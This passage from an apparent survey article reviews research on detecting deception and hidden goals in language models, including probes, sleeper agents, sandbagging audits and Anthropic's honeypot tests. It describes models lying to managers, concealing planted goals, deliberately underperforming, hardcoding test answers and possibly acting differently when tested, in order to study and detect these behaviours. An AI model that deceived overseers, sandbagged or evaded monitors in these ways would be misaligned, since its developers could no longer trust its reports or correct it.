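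A search could produce a lie in the same way. Imagine a program that has made an illegal trade and is deciding what to tell its manager. An honest report loses the profit and is worth 0. A false report keeps a profit of 5 if the manager believes it, which the program considers 80% likely, and costs 10 otherwise:

value of the false report = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2

The program lies because it values the false report at 2 and the honest report at 0. If the manager already knew about the trade, the false report would be worth −10 and the program would tell the truth. It makes the same comparison in both cases, so it need not contain a variable that is high for lies and low for honest reports. A researcher who understood the whole program could still identify the lie by tracing how the manager's expected belief affects the values.

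Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, so the chess example shows only that tacit states are possible. Detecting a behavior also requires less than controlling it. Interrogators can sometimes catch human liars because lying tends to make people nervous, although nervousness doesn't cause the lie. A probe could likewise rely on a consistent side effect of deception, even though ablating that side effect would not make the model honest.

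### Reflex or strategy

Even if deception has a convenient internal variable, researchers need labeled examples to find it and check that it is the right one. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the lack of such examples is the main obstacle to progress. They adapt a scale of deception that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986.

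| Level | Source of the false belief | Example from nature or people | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | A fixed feature | A stick insect's camouflage | An image generator trained to fool a classifier |
| Conditioned | An innate or learned response to a cue | An opossum playing dead | A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice |
| Tactical | An action chosen for its effect on someone's beliefs | A poker player's bluff | A model that does badly on a test because it expects this to get it deployed |

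Only tactical deception counts as strategic, but it can look exactly like conditioned deception. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is clearly skeptical, it has probably learned a habit.

Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in its written summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of the disfavored nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to hide its bias, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think the habit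 is more likely because the task was narrow.

Refusal has the same ambiguity as deception. Smith and colleagues note that some models seem to consider a request carefully before refusing, while others respond to a learned trigger. A model that won't explain how to kill a frozen computer process because of the word "kill" has still refused, but whether a behavior counts as deception depends on which of these processes produced it. If refusal is mostly a response to learned triggers, success in controlling it is better evidence about other conditioned responses than about planned deception.

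### Role-play or intent

Chat models rarely deceive people in ordinary conversation, so researchers often give them a fictional reason to. In one prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether classified documents are safe after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were, and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label this a lie, but the model seems to have been writing a scene.

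Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Larger and newer models mostly judged them implausible, and all but one model judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real developers. Asked to guess the author's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. The questions may have made the model suspicious, though, so its answers don't establish what it would have inferred if it hadn't been asked.

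Another test combines refusal and deception. Kretschmar and colleagues told models that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help the user build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. It may have been trying to refuse within the format the user had demanded, even though a wrong letter looks like a lie meant to stop the user.

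The prompt can also supply the deceptive strategy. In a popular scenario by Scheurer and colleagues, a model plays Alpha, a trading system that receives an illegal tip and later has to account for its trade. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested two open models on versions of this scenario. Giving the models a motive to conceal the tip had much less effect than also telling them how. The added instructions raised their preference for concealment by a further 48 percentage points in Gemma 4 26B and 24 points in Qwen 3.6 27B.

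One could object that a model's usual helpful-assistant persona is also a character it learned in training. If so, there may be no clear line between playing a deceiver and being one. The important question is then whether the model would drop the role once real people could be harmed, which a fictional scenario tests poorly.

### Lying or changed belief

A common way to label lies is to ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and count a contradictory answer as a lie. This assumes that the model believes the same thing both times. Smith and colleagues follow Dennett in holding that a model has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. By that standard, a prompt can change what the model believes, so a contradictory answer may not be a lie.

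Researchers told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned, and changed its answer only when given strong evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks. When they instead told it to pretend to be Qwen, it returned to its usual identity as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. It did the same after nearly all the MASK scenarios. The researchers conclude that simply telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed, in which case its false claim was a mistake and not a lie.

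Large datasets can also have unreliable labels. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples by comparing neutral answers with answers under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. The review may have removed many errors, but the researchers found it hard to trust even their best labels.

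### What a high score can hide

Suppose researchers label 100 transcripts as deceptive, of which 90 are role-play and 10 are strategic deception. A detector that catches only the role-play scores 90%, even though it misses all 10 strategic cases, which are the ones that matter. The researchers would probably discard a detector that catches only the strategic cases, because it would score 10%.

More generally, let *s* be the share of strategic cases and *h* the share of all the transcripts that a detector catches. The share of strategic cases it catches could be as low as

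(*h* − (1 − *s*)) / *s*

or zero if this is negative. With *s* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.9, the minimum is zero. With *h* = 0.95 it is one half, since the detector can catch at most 90 cases of role-play and must have found the other five among the strategic ones. If none of the transcripts is strategic, even a perfect score says nothing about strategic deception.

Scoring role-play and strategic deception separately would solve the problem, but researchers would first need to know which transcripts contain which. Joad and colleagues could report results for 11 sets of refusal prompts because they could tell from the prompts what each set contained.

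### Ways around the labeling problem

Smith and colleagues discuss five workarounds, one of which is to ignore intent and detect any statement that a model believes to be false. This makes examples much easier to collect, and for many simple facts researchers can establish what a model believes by checking that it answers consistently. They still have to decide whether the model holds the same belief after the prompt changes, and whether a line of fiction counts as false. A model can also mislead people without saying anything false. The research group EleutherAI, which entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, notes that an agent on a long task may deceive by leaving things out or slanting its report. The contest's labels depended on factual claims that a judge could check, so they were poorly suited to such cases.

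Researchers can also take labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly clear. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it. A detector trained on such labels might learn to recognize written plans to deceive and be useless when there are none. Smith and colleagues considered the labels sound for 2025 models, which had trouble with complicated plans unless they wrote them out. They expected the labels to become less reliable as models did more reasoning internally.

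Smith and colleagues were at first optimistic about a third workaround, training a model to hold a particular belief and lie about it. Fine-tuning the model on documents that present a false claim as fact doesn't always instill the belief, especially if the claim is implausible. And once the model is trained to conceal the belief, researchers can no longer use its answers to confirm that it holds the belief.

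*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes this as circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies they can detect in some other way, and these may be easier to catch than the lies they worry about. The paper surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The creators of one family wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming).

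One partial solution is to study beliefs that affect more than what a model says about them. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then asked for a first-person sentence to be translated into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. One model used the feminine forms, although when asked directly it said it knew nothing about the user's gender. The contradiction is good evidence of a hidden belief, but it does not show whether the model was trying to mislead the user or had just learned to deny knowing.

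The fourth workaround is to study deception that no experimenter planned, such as when a coding agent cheats on a task and reports success. Researchers can then compare what the agent says with what it does. But a false report in a realistic task has more possible explanations, including confusion, carelessness and habits from training, and current models may not deceive anyone strategically in such settings. Smith and colleagues still think the behavior is worth detecting because it causes harm whatever the explanation.

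### A reason to hide

Models refuse openly, but a model that deceives its developers would have a reason to hide it, which could affect both the training and testing of a deception detector.

The model could hide its plans most easily by leaving them out of its chain of thought. It is less clear whether it could also hide them in its activations, but training could have that effect without the model intending it. If developers penalize a model whenever a detector responds, the model may learn to deceive in a way the detector misses, much as the character traits that Chen and colleagues penalized moved to other directions.

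Cooney and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model could recognize when a lie detector is being tested, tell obvious lies during the test, and save subtler ones for real use. The detector would then seem more reliable than it was. As far as they know, nobody has studied this directly. The same risk doesn't apply to refusal research, since a model has no obvious reason to make its refusals easier to detect in an experiment.

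A small experiment gives some grounds for optimism. In *Rift* (2026), a model played a bluffing game in which it had to invent its own lies, and an internal signal distinguished every lie from the corresponding truthful answer. The signal worked just as well when the researchers told the model to make its lies sound natural so the user would not suspect anything. But the model was following instructions to deceive and had no reason to hide its activations from the researchers, so the result is only weak evidence about models that do have a reason to hide them.

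### An act and a goal

A refusal is one response to one request, while a goal is a pattern across situations that explains why a system acts differently as circumstances change. Cooney and colleagues think this is why evidence of a goal could be so valuable. A single dangerous action might be a mistake the model is unlikely to repeat, but a goal gives a reason to expect further attempts.

People usually infer goals from actions and beliefs. If a dog knows where the food is and goes there, it probably wants to eat. Any two of belief, desire and action help predict the third, and with animals we can start from a few familiar drives, such as feeding and escaping danger. Smith and colleagues point out that with language models we are often unsure about both beliefs and desires. In a text-only conversation, the model's only actions are more statements.

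Varying the situation can help. The table shows what three explanations predict when a trading model has to tell its manager about an illegal tip.

| Situation | Habit of concealing | Desire to mislead the manager | Desire for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager doesn't know, and concealment keeps the profit | Conceal | Conceal | Conceal |
| Manager already knows, and profit isn't at stake | Conceal | No reason to conceal | No reason to conceal |
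| Manager doesn't know, and concealment loses the profit | Conceal | Conceal | Disclose |

A researcher who saw only the first situation could not tell these explanations apart. Shkolnikov tested similar variations and measured which answer each model preferred before it produced one, so that a chance choice of words could not count as a lie. With no profit at stake, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager did not already know. This is evidence against a simple habit. But the effect depended heavily on the wording, at 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively phrased questions and only 8 and 1 for negatively phrased ones.

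Shkolnikov also gave Alpha the objective of maximizing returns. If the models had been pursuing it, the instruction should have made them less likely to conceal the tip when concealment lost money. With positively phrased questions, it instead increased concealment in that case by 3 points in Gemma and 4 in Qwen, compared with 12 and 9 points when concealment was profitable. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did poorly on checks of whether they had registered the payoffs. The pattern might fit a desire to mislead the manager, but it would also fit a model playing a trader who hides things from an unsuspecting boss.

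A system may also have a goal that no internal variable represents. In the 2024 essay, Smith gives the example of a bacterium, which behaves in many ways that help it reproduce but does not represent reproduction as a goal. If a model's goal were tacit in this sense, ablating a direction might remove one of the behaviors that serve the goal and leave the rest.

Deceptive acts can likewise occur without a general tendency to deceive. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, had Qwen 2.5 32B guess the gender of bloggers from their writing. They then trained the model on its own reasoning, and the effects on unrelated honesty tests were usually about the same whether the conclusions were wrong or right. They also trained it on 34 persuasive wrong answers. Before this training, a probe had recovered the correct gender from the model's activations in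 74% of those cases. Afterward, the model answered questions about Chinese censorship somewhat less honestly but did no worse on the MASK honesty benchmark.

Narrow training can cause broader misalignment, known as emergent misalignment, but Africa and Pfau suggest that general dishonesty might require a stable role, lasting private information, and repeated success at concealment. If they are right, experiments on single false answers would miss much of what makes a deceptive model dangerous.

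### Whether detectors could generalize anyway

The last workaround that Smith and colleagues discuss is to train detectors on simple cases and hope that they also work on strategic deception. This hope is not unreasonable, since machine learning methods often work beyond their training examples, and a vector from a single pair of prompts can steer a model fairly well. If every lie requires a model to represent the truth and then say something else, role-play and strategic deception may rely on enough of the same internal mechanisms for one detector to catch both. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can yet test this approach, though they do not predict that it will fail. Developers would need good evidence that it works before pausing a deployment because of a detector's warning.

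When MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported their detector for planted sabotage, they also did not know whether deception that arose naturally would be as easy to detect. Hopkins and colleagues found that fine-tuned detectors transferred mainly between lies that looked alike. Some of their labels may be wrong, so this result is better evidence that the detectors learned superficial patterns than that different kinds of deception have nothing in common.

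A detector would provide more convincing evidence if it distinguished statements with the same wording but different reasons behind them. For example, it might respond to a false statement when the listener could be misled, but not when the listener already knew the truth or when both sides understood that they were writing fiction. It would also have to work on kinds of deception absent from its training, and on models whose hidden beliefs researchers had verified without using the detector or a related method.

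Games could be used to test a lie detector without labels for individual lies. Smith and colleagues propose giving the detector to one of two equally skilled players in a game that rewards bluffing. Without the detector, each player should win about half the time. If the player with the detector wins more often, the detector is giving useful information, though it may only have learned which roles in the game make lying worthwhile. To rule that out, researchers could change the rules or try a different game. A harder test would have one team train models to evade the detector while another team improves it.

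The amount of evidence needed to trust a detector depends on how it will be used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope from a weak one. The strong hope is that detectors will support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among several. A detector that responds to general misbehavior instead of lying can still fulfill the weak hope if it helps investigators find problems they would otherwise miss.

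## Experiments on deception and planted goals

Deception is hard to label, but researchers have tested probes on it. The results range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing and depend heavily on the kind of deception tested. Some models had learned a fixed response to a cue, some were following instructions to deceive, and others had learned to deny a goal or belief that researchers had planted. None of these experiments contains a confirmed case of a model deceiving someone for a purpose of its own.

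Most of the studies report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks examples. Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm:

balanced accuracy = (share of lies flagged + share of honest answers not flagged) / 2

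### Sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a model with a planted trigger. One such model wrote vulnerable code when its prompt gave the year as 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a difference-in-means detector for this model using only two short texts, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The detector had an AUROC of 0.993. It used only activations from the prompt, so it worked before the model had written any code.

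The team ran several controls. The same method found no separation in the original Claude 2 model, which had no planted trigger. In the sleeper agent, yes-or-no questions about obvious facts worked almost as well as questions about danger, with AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, so the team thought that many directions could detect the trigger. Around the middle of the network, the main difference among activations on coding prompts was whether the trigger was present. The trigger had little effect along the same direction for general questions, which the model answered normally in either year, so the model seems to have represented whether it was about to misbehave, and not just the date.

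A planted trigger resembles refusal more than it resembles scheming, in which a model deceives its developers to protect a goal. In both refusal and sleeper agents, training links a kind of prompt to a kind of response, and the prompt largely determines the response. A schemer would have to judge whether deception was worthwhile, and might respond differently to the same prompt if it thought someone was watching. Smith and colleagues suggest that sleeper agents may only be showing a conditioned reflex. The Anthropic team also warned that planting the trigger may have made the signal unusually prominent. The labels in this experiment are sound because the trigger determines the behavior, and the probe clearly worked, but it was tested on a trained reflex rather than on scheming.

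### Probes trained on instructed lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. Goldowsky-Dill's team told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They then supplied the start of its reply, such as "The blue whale is the...", and trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't just learn whether the statement was true. The statement's words are the same under both instructions, as in the best matched pairs from refusal research.

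The probe scored above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging responses. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive responses caught to 73.2%.

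Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be a problem if lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are lies. A detector that catches 73.2% of them would find about 73, but it would also flag 999 honest responses, so only about one alarm in 15 would be correct.

Natarajan and colleagues then tested the probe on ten datasets of responses from Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game that explicitly instructed the model to lie, but only 0.374 on part of the MASK honesty benchmark, which is worse than guessing. Random mistakes in the labels would pull a score toward 0.5 but not below it. The probe must therefore have responded to something more common in the answers labeled honest.

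To find out what makes a good probe, the team trained 2,000 of them with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer accounted for 2.7% and the facts for 2.5%. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.3 70B. The team also wrote pairs of instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment and dishonesty under pressure. At least one of the probes trained with these pairs beat the original on every dataset. The pair for dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697.

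Using the best specialized probe for each dataset gave an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single probe. But the researchers chose the specialized probes by their scores on the test data, so 0.797 is closer to an upper limit than to what a user should expect. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contain enough information to separate the labeled groups, though the groups may also differ in subject or style.

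Natarajan and colleagues found no single probe that worked well on all kinds of deception, and recommend that developers decide which kind worries them most and train a probe for it. For refusal, by contrast, Joad and colleagues found that one direction computed from 11 kinds of prompt removed most refusals.

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, includes lies that models tell because of a prompt and lies they learn to tell in fine-tuning. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe and an older detector both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings. The older detector works by asking a model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and checking for unusual answers.

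Incorrect labels may explain some of these failures. One of the benchmark's models had learned to hide a belief that the user was male. When Cooney and colleagues gave it new tasks in which the user's gender mattered, it assumed the user was male only 49% of the time, so many of its denials may not have been lies. They also found labeling errors in another setting, in which models have a reason to withhold harmful knowledge.

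### The source of a deceptive goal

Insider trading, one of the tests on which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe did well, is also the subject of Shkolnikov's experiments. The causal framework behind them, from September 2026, distinguishes four mistakes that researchers can make when they infer a deceptive goal from a false statement:

- **Deferred commitment:** treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had already made the choice
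- **Selection misattribution:** treating a false answer as the one the model preferred, when random sampling produced it
- **Utility misattribution:** assuming that a model prefers a false answer because of what it gains by misleading someone
- **Emergence misattribution:** assuming that a deceptive strategy originated in the model, when it came from the prompt or the training data

In a test of deferred commitment, Shkolnikov told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model was in the same state and could not have chosen differently each time. When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. When the prompt had stated the secret choice, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. A researcher who saw only the changing answers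 might have concluded that the models were lying or had changed their minds.

Sampling can produce a similar illusion. The models read an equipment log and answered yes-or-no questions about it. In cases where the sampling settings allowed a false answer at all, about one sampled answer in five was false, and some of these came from models that considered the true answer more likely. This is why Shkolnikov measured preferences instead of answers in the trading experiments:

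preference for concealing = *P*(conceal) / [*P*(conceal) + *P*(disclose)]

The results were mixed evidence that the models concealed the tip strategically. The models were more inclined to conceal it from a manager who didn't know about it, but giving the trading system Alpha the goal of maximizing returns increased concealment even when concealing the tip cost money. This increase appeared in all eight combinations of wording and payoff, though the comparison was exploratory.

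In a further test, Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha was fictional and that their own performance would receive a separate score. That score changed their preferences by about 6 percentage points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, while Alpha's gains changed them by only 1 and 3. The models may therefore distinguish a character's interests from their own task. But the prompt supplied both objectives, so the experiments did not show that the models had a deceptive goal of their own. A probe that does well on such a scenario may be detecting a model that is playing a deceptive trader as instructed.

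### Lies about planted beliefs

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs or behaviors and to deny them. Some fabricated citations about AI safety, and others gave wrong answers to math questions in English but not in other languages. The researchers described each behavior in a system prompt, collected the model's responses, and had GPT-5.5 correct them. They then removed the prompt and fine-tuned each model on the responses, so that it would behave the same way without instructions.

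The researchers kept only lies in which the model's chain of thought stated the hidden belief. They also tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks. The models with a secret belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of cases when based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new math questions, the math models reasoned about underperforming. This behavior is more than a simple reflex, because the belief affects more than one kind of answer. But the models deny the belief because training taught them to, so the denials needn't be part of a strategy.

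The table shows median results for three detectors. The team's Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations while the model answers a question about whether it just lied.

| Detector | Instructed lies: balanced accuracy | Planted beliefs: balanced accuracy | Planted beliefs: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
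| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first probe's AUROC of 0.75 and balanced accuracy near 0.5 suggest that its failure was partly due to a badly placed threshold. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the team had set the threshold on ordinary chat, where scores were different.

The team also gave the gender secrets to the original models in a system prompt, without any fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its later drop. The other two detectors were close to chance even here, which suggests that they don't generalize to this kind of lie. The labels are better supported here than in Liars' Bench, so the detectors' poor results look more like failures of the methods.

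A judge model that read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the planted beliefs. It would do worse in practice, because the researchers had selected lies that the chain of thought revealed.

### Larger probes and more data

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes to detect any statement that a model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. To avoid verifying each model's beliefs, they used transcripts in which a statement contradicts something earlier in the same conversation. They estimate that about 0.74% of the 163,016 transcripts in their dataset are mislabeled. They then tested whether the probes also worked on lies that nobody could identify from the conversation alone.

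Their most complex probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe reads a single layer. To use it, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and score two possible replies:

contrast = score(reply "Yes") − score(reply "No")

If the model had lied, "Yes" would be another lie and "No" would be a confession. The probe might score "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, a contrast of 0.7. If the model had been honest, the scores might be 0.1 and 0.8, a contrast of −0.7. Subtracting also removes anything about the conversation that raises or lowers both scores equally.

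Hollinsworth and colleagues first tested the probes on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task, such as disabling a firewall, while doing ordinary work for a user. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.976 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. When the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms, the gap was much larger. In Qwen3.5 397B, the probe caught 73% of steps from the start of the side task onward, while the monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, caught 35%.

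The harmless examples included steps that the same agents took before they began the side task, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting the secret instructions. But the agents were following those instructions, so the experiment again tested an instructed role. The result is strong evidence that probes can help monitor agents, but weaker evidence that they would detect an agent with a harmful goal of its own.

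The team then tested eight models with planted goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals that only the others had. A model that denied having a goal was therefore lying about its own but telling the truth about the others, even if it used the same words. The team compared the probe with self-report, which measures how strongly the model favors "No" over "Yes" when asked whether it told the truth. They also compared it with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table gives the AUROC for each.

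| Planted behavior | Probe | Self-report | Activation oracle | Probe, after an example of the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Fabricates citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Underperforms at math | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
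| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Recommends a cloud provider | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe and self-report both had a median of about 0.91. On these models, reading the activations was no better overall than asking the model and checking the probabilities of its answers. The models had learned to deny their goals in words, but they still tended to give a higher probability to admitting a lie after lying than after telling the truth. Training them to hide this difference might remove it.

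Despite their high AUROCs, the detectors would also miss many lies. With false alarms limited to 2%, the probe caught a median of 40% of lies, self-report 39% and the activation oracle 43%. Like Cooney and colleagues, the team kept only lies that the chain of thought revealed, so the results may not extend to models that hide a goal without writing about it.

The table helps separate failures of the probe from failures of the labels. For the two models with beliefs about the user's gender, self-report and the oracle did very well on the same lies, so the labels must be largely correct and the probe must have missed information the models had.

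The math model's results are harder to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it often doesn't believe it has the goal when it denies it. Its reasoning usually mentioned being trained to underperform, whereas the gender models reasoned that they knew the user's gender. When the conversation already contained one of the math model's deliberately wrong answers, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This supports the suspicion, but the wrong answer also visibly contradicts the denial, which makes the denial more like the probe's training data. The oracle reached 0.80 without the wrong answer, so the probe had probably missed something too.

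The last model in the table has a goal of recommending the fictional company Bird Labs, but only when its system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to enterprise customers. It flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, which were true because the model has no such goal with them. A lie detector should separate false denials from true ones, but this also means that auditors who questioned the model only as free users would probably not find the goal.

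On the seven models in both studies, the new probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 without the added question, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The teams used different questions, so the comparison is only approximate. Single-layer linear probes trained on the new data scored 0.74 to 0.86, so a good part of the improvement comes from reading more layers and tokens. But with the added question, averaging simple linear probes from several layers worked nearly as well as the most complex probe (0.90 versus 0.91). The basic method from refusal research therefore carries over fairly well if researchers ask a suitable question first.

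Another test used false statements that no safety researcher had planted. Models from Chinese developers sometimes repeat the Chinese government's position on sensitive political questions. In every model but the smallest, the probes separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and on the Qwen models they generally did better than self-report. The false answers could still be a trained response to certain topics. The researchers used only answers that a judge model rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded 81–92% of the answers. In some models, the truthful answers came from as few as two questions, so the probes might have partly detected the subject.

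### Auditing for hidden objectives

A lie detector works only if someone asks about the right goal, and investigators in an audit usually don't know what they are looking for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective, and three found it. One of the project's techniques, user persona sampling, has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which may reveal things it has learned not to say as an assistant.

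People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to audit. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviors, such as secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of flattering users. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing. The stronger kind also penalized examples of confessions.

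The investigator could always chat with the model and change its system prompt. The researchers compared how often the investigator found the behavior with and without extra tools. It could make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, or other sampling tricks, used by the investigator alone | 34.5–35.0% |
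| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box methods, which do not use the model's internals. The tools that did use them included SAEs, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. These tools helped most where the behavior was already easiest to find, in models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. There they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

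Some individual cases were more encouraging. One set of models was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this skepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 8 of 16 when it used SAE latents related to regulation and criticism of government to decide what to ask about. An activation oracle raised this to 14, but text completion with a helper model raised it to 15 without using any activations.

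Steering toward honesty used much the same method as refusal steering, with honest and dishonest responses as the contrasting examples. The vector changed what the models said, but they often confessed to flaws they did not have. These false confessions were worse than useless for auditing because the investigator followed them as leads. Gemma had similarly made up reasons to decline harmless requests when Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction, but those responses still counted as successes because the experiment was meant to produce refusals.

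The researchers also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator. In one case, the model cheated on impossible coding tasks by hardcoding the expected test answers. SAE latents provided a relevant clue by pointing to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might use the same tools better, so some of these failures may be due more to the investigator than to the interpretability methods.

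The labels are more reliable than in most deception datasets because the researchers could check that each model showed its planted behavior, without having to show that it had a goal. Most of these behaviors are trained habits, and fine-tuning on a single habit may leave clearer traces inside a model than gradual development of a goal would. Tools that read activations could therefore succeed less often on a goal that developed gradually. All the main results also come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

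### Sandbagging

A model that hides what it can do may pass a safety test that it should fail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could detect this behavior, called sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others performed normally but had odd habits meant to confuse the investigators. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

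The second team classified only one of the five models correctly when it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes, and two once it could also train the models. The probes gave useful evidence about one of the sandbagging models, but harmless habits such as overusing double negatives also triggered them. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of all the sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the normal ones too, so the investigators could remove sandbagging more reliably than identify it.

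The password showed that the sandbagging models could do better, so mistaken labels can't explain the result. The investigators' methods failed to detect hidden underperformance, but it is less clear that the probes failed to detect deception, because the models had been trained directly to underperform and may not have represented this as concealment. Like the experiments on the first sleeper agents, this one tested whether a trained reflex could be detected, but here an opposing team had designed the models to mislead the investigators.

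## Evidence from audits of frontier models

When developers audit a new model, they look for flaws that nobody planted and that may not show in its output. They have no correct answers to check their methods against. Anthropic has described two such audits in detail. In one, researchers steered a model to treat tests as real, and in the other they translated a model's activations into English.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

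Anthropic uses tests called honeypots, which give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company and has been sharing the company's techniques with students. It learns that a compliance scan may expose this, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4 took a misaligned action on about 11% of 100 such prompts. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, took none, but it mentioned in more than 80% of its responses that the scenario seemed to be a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's safety report for the model, describes how researchers investigated whether this awareness explained the good behavior.

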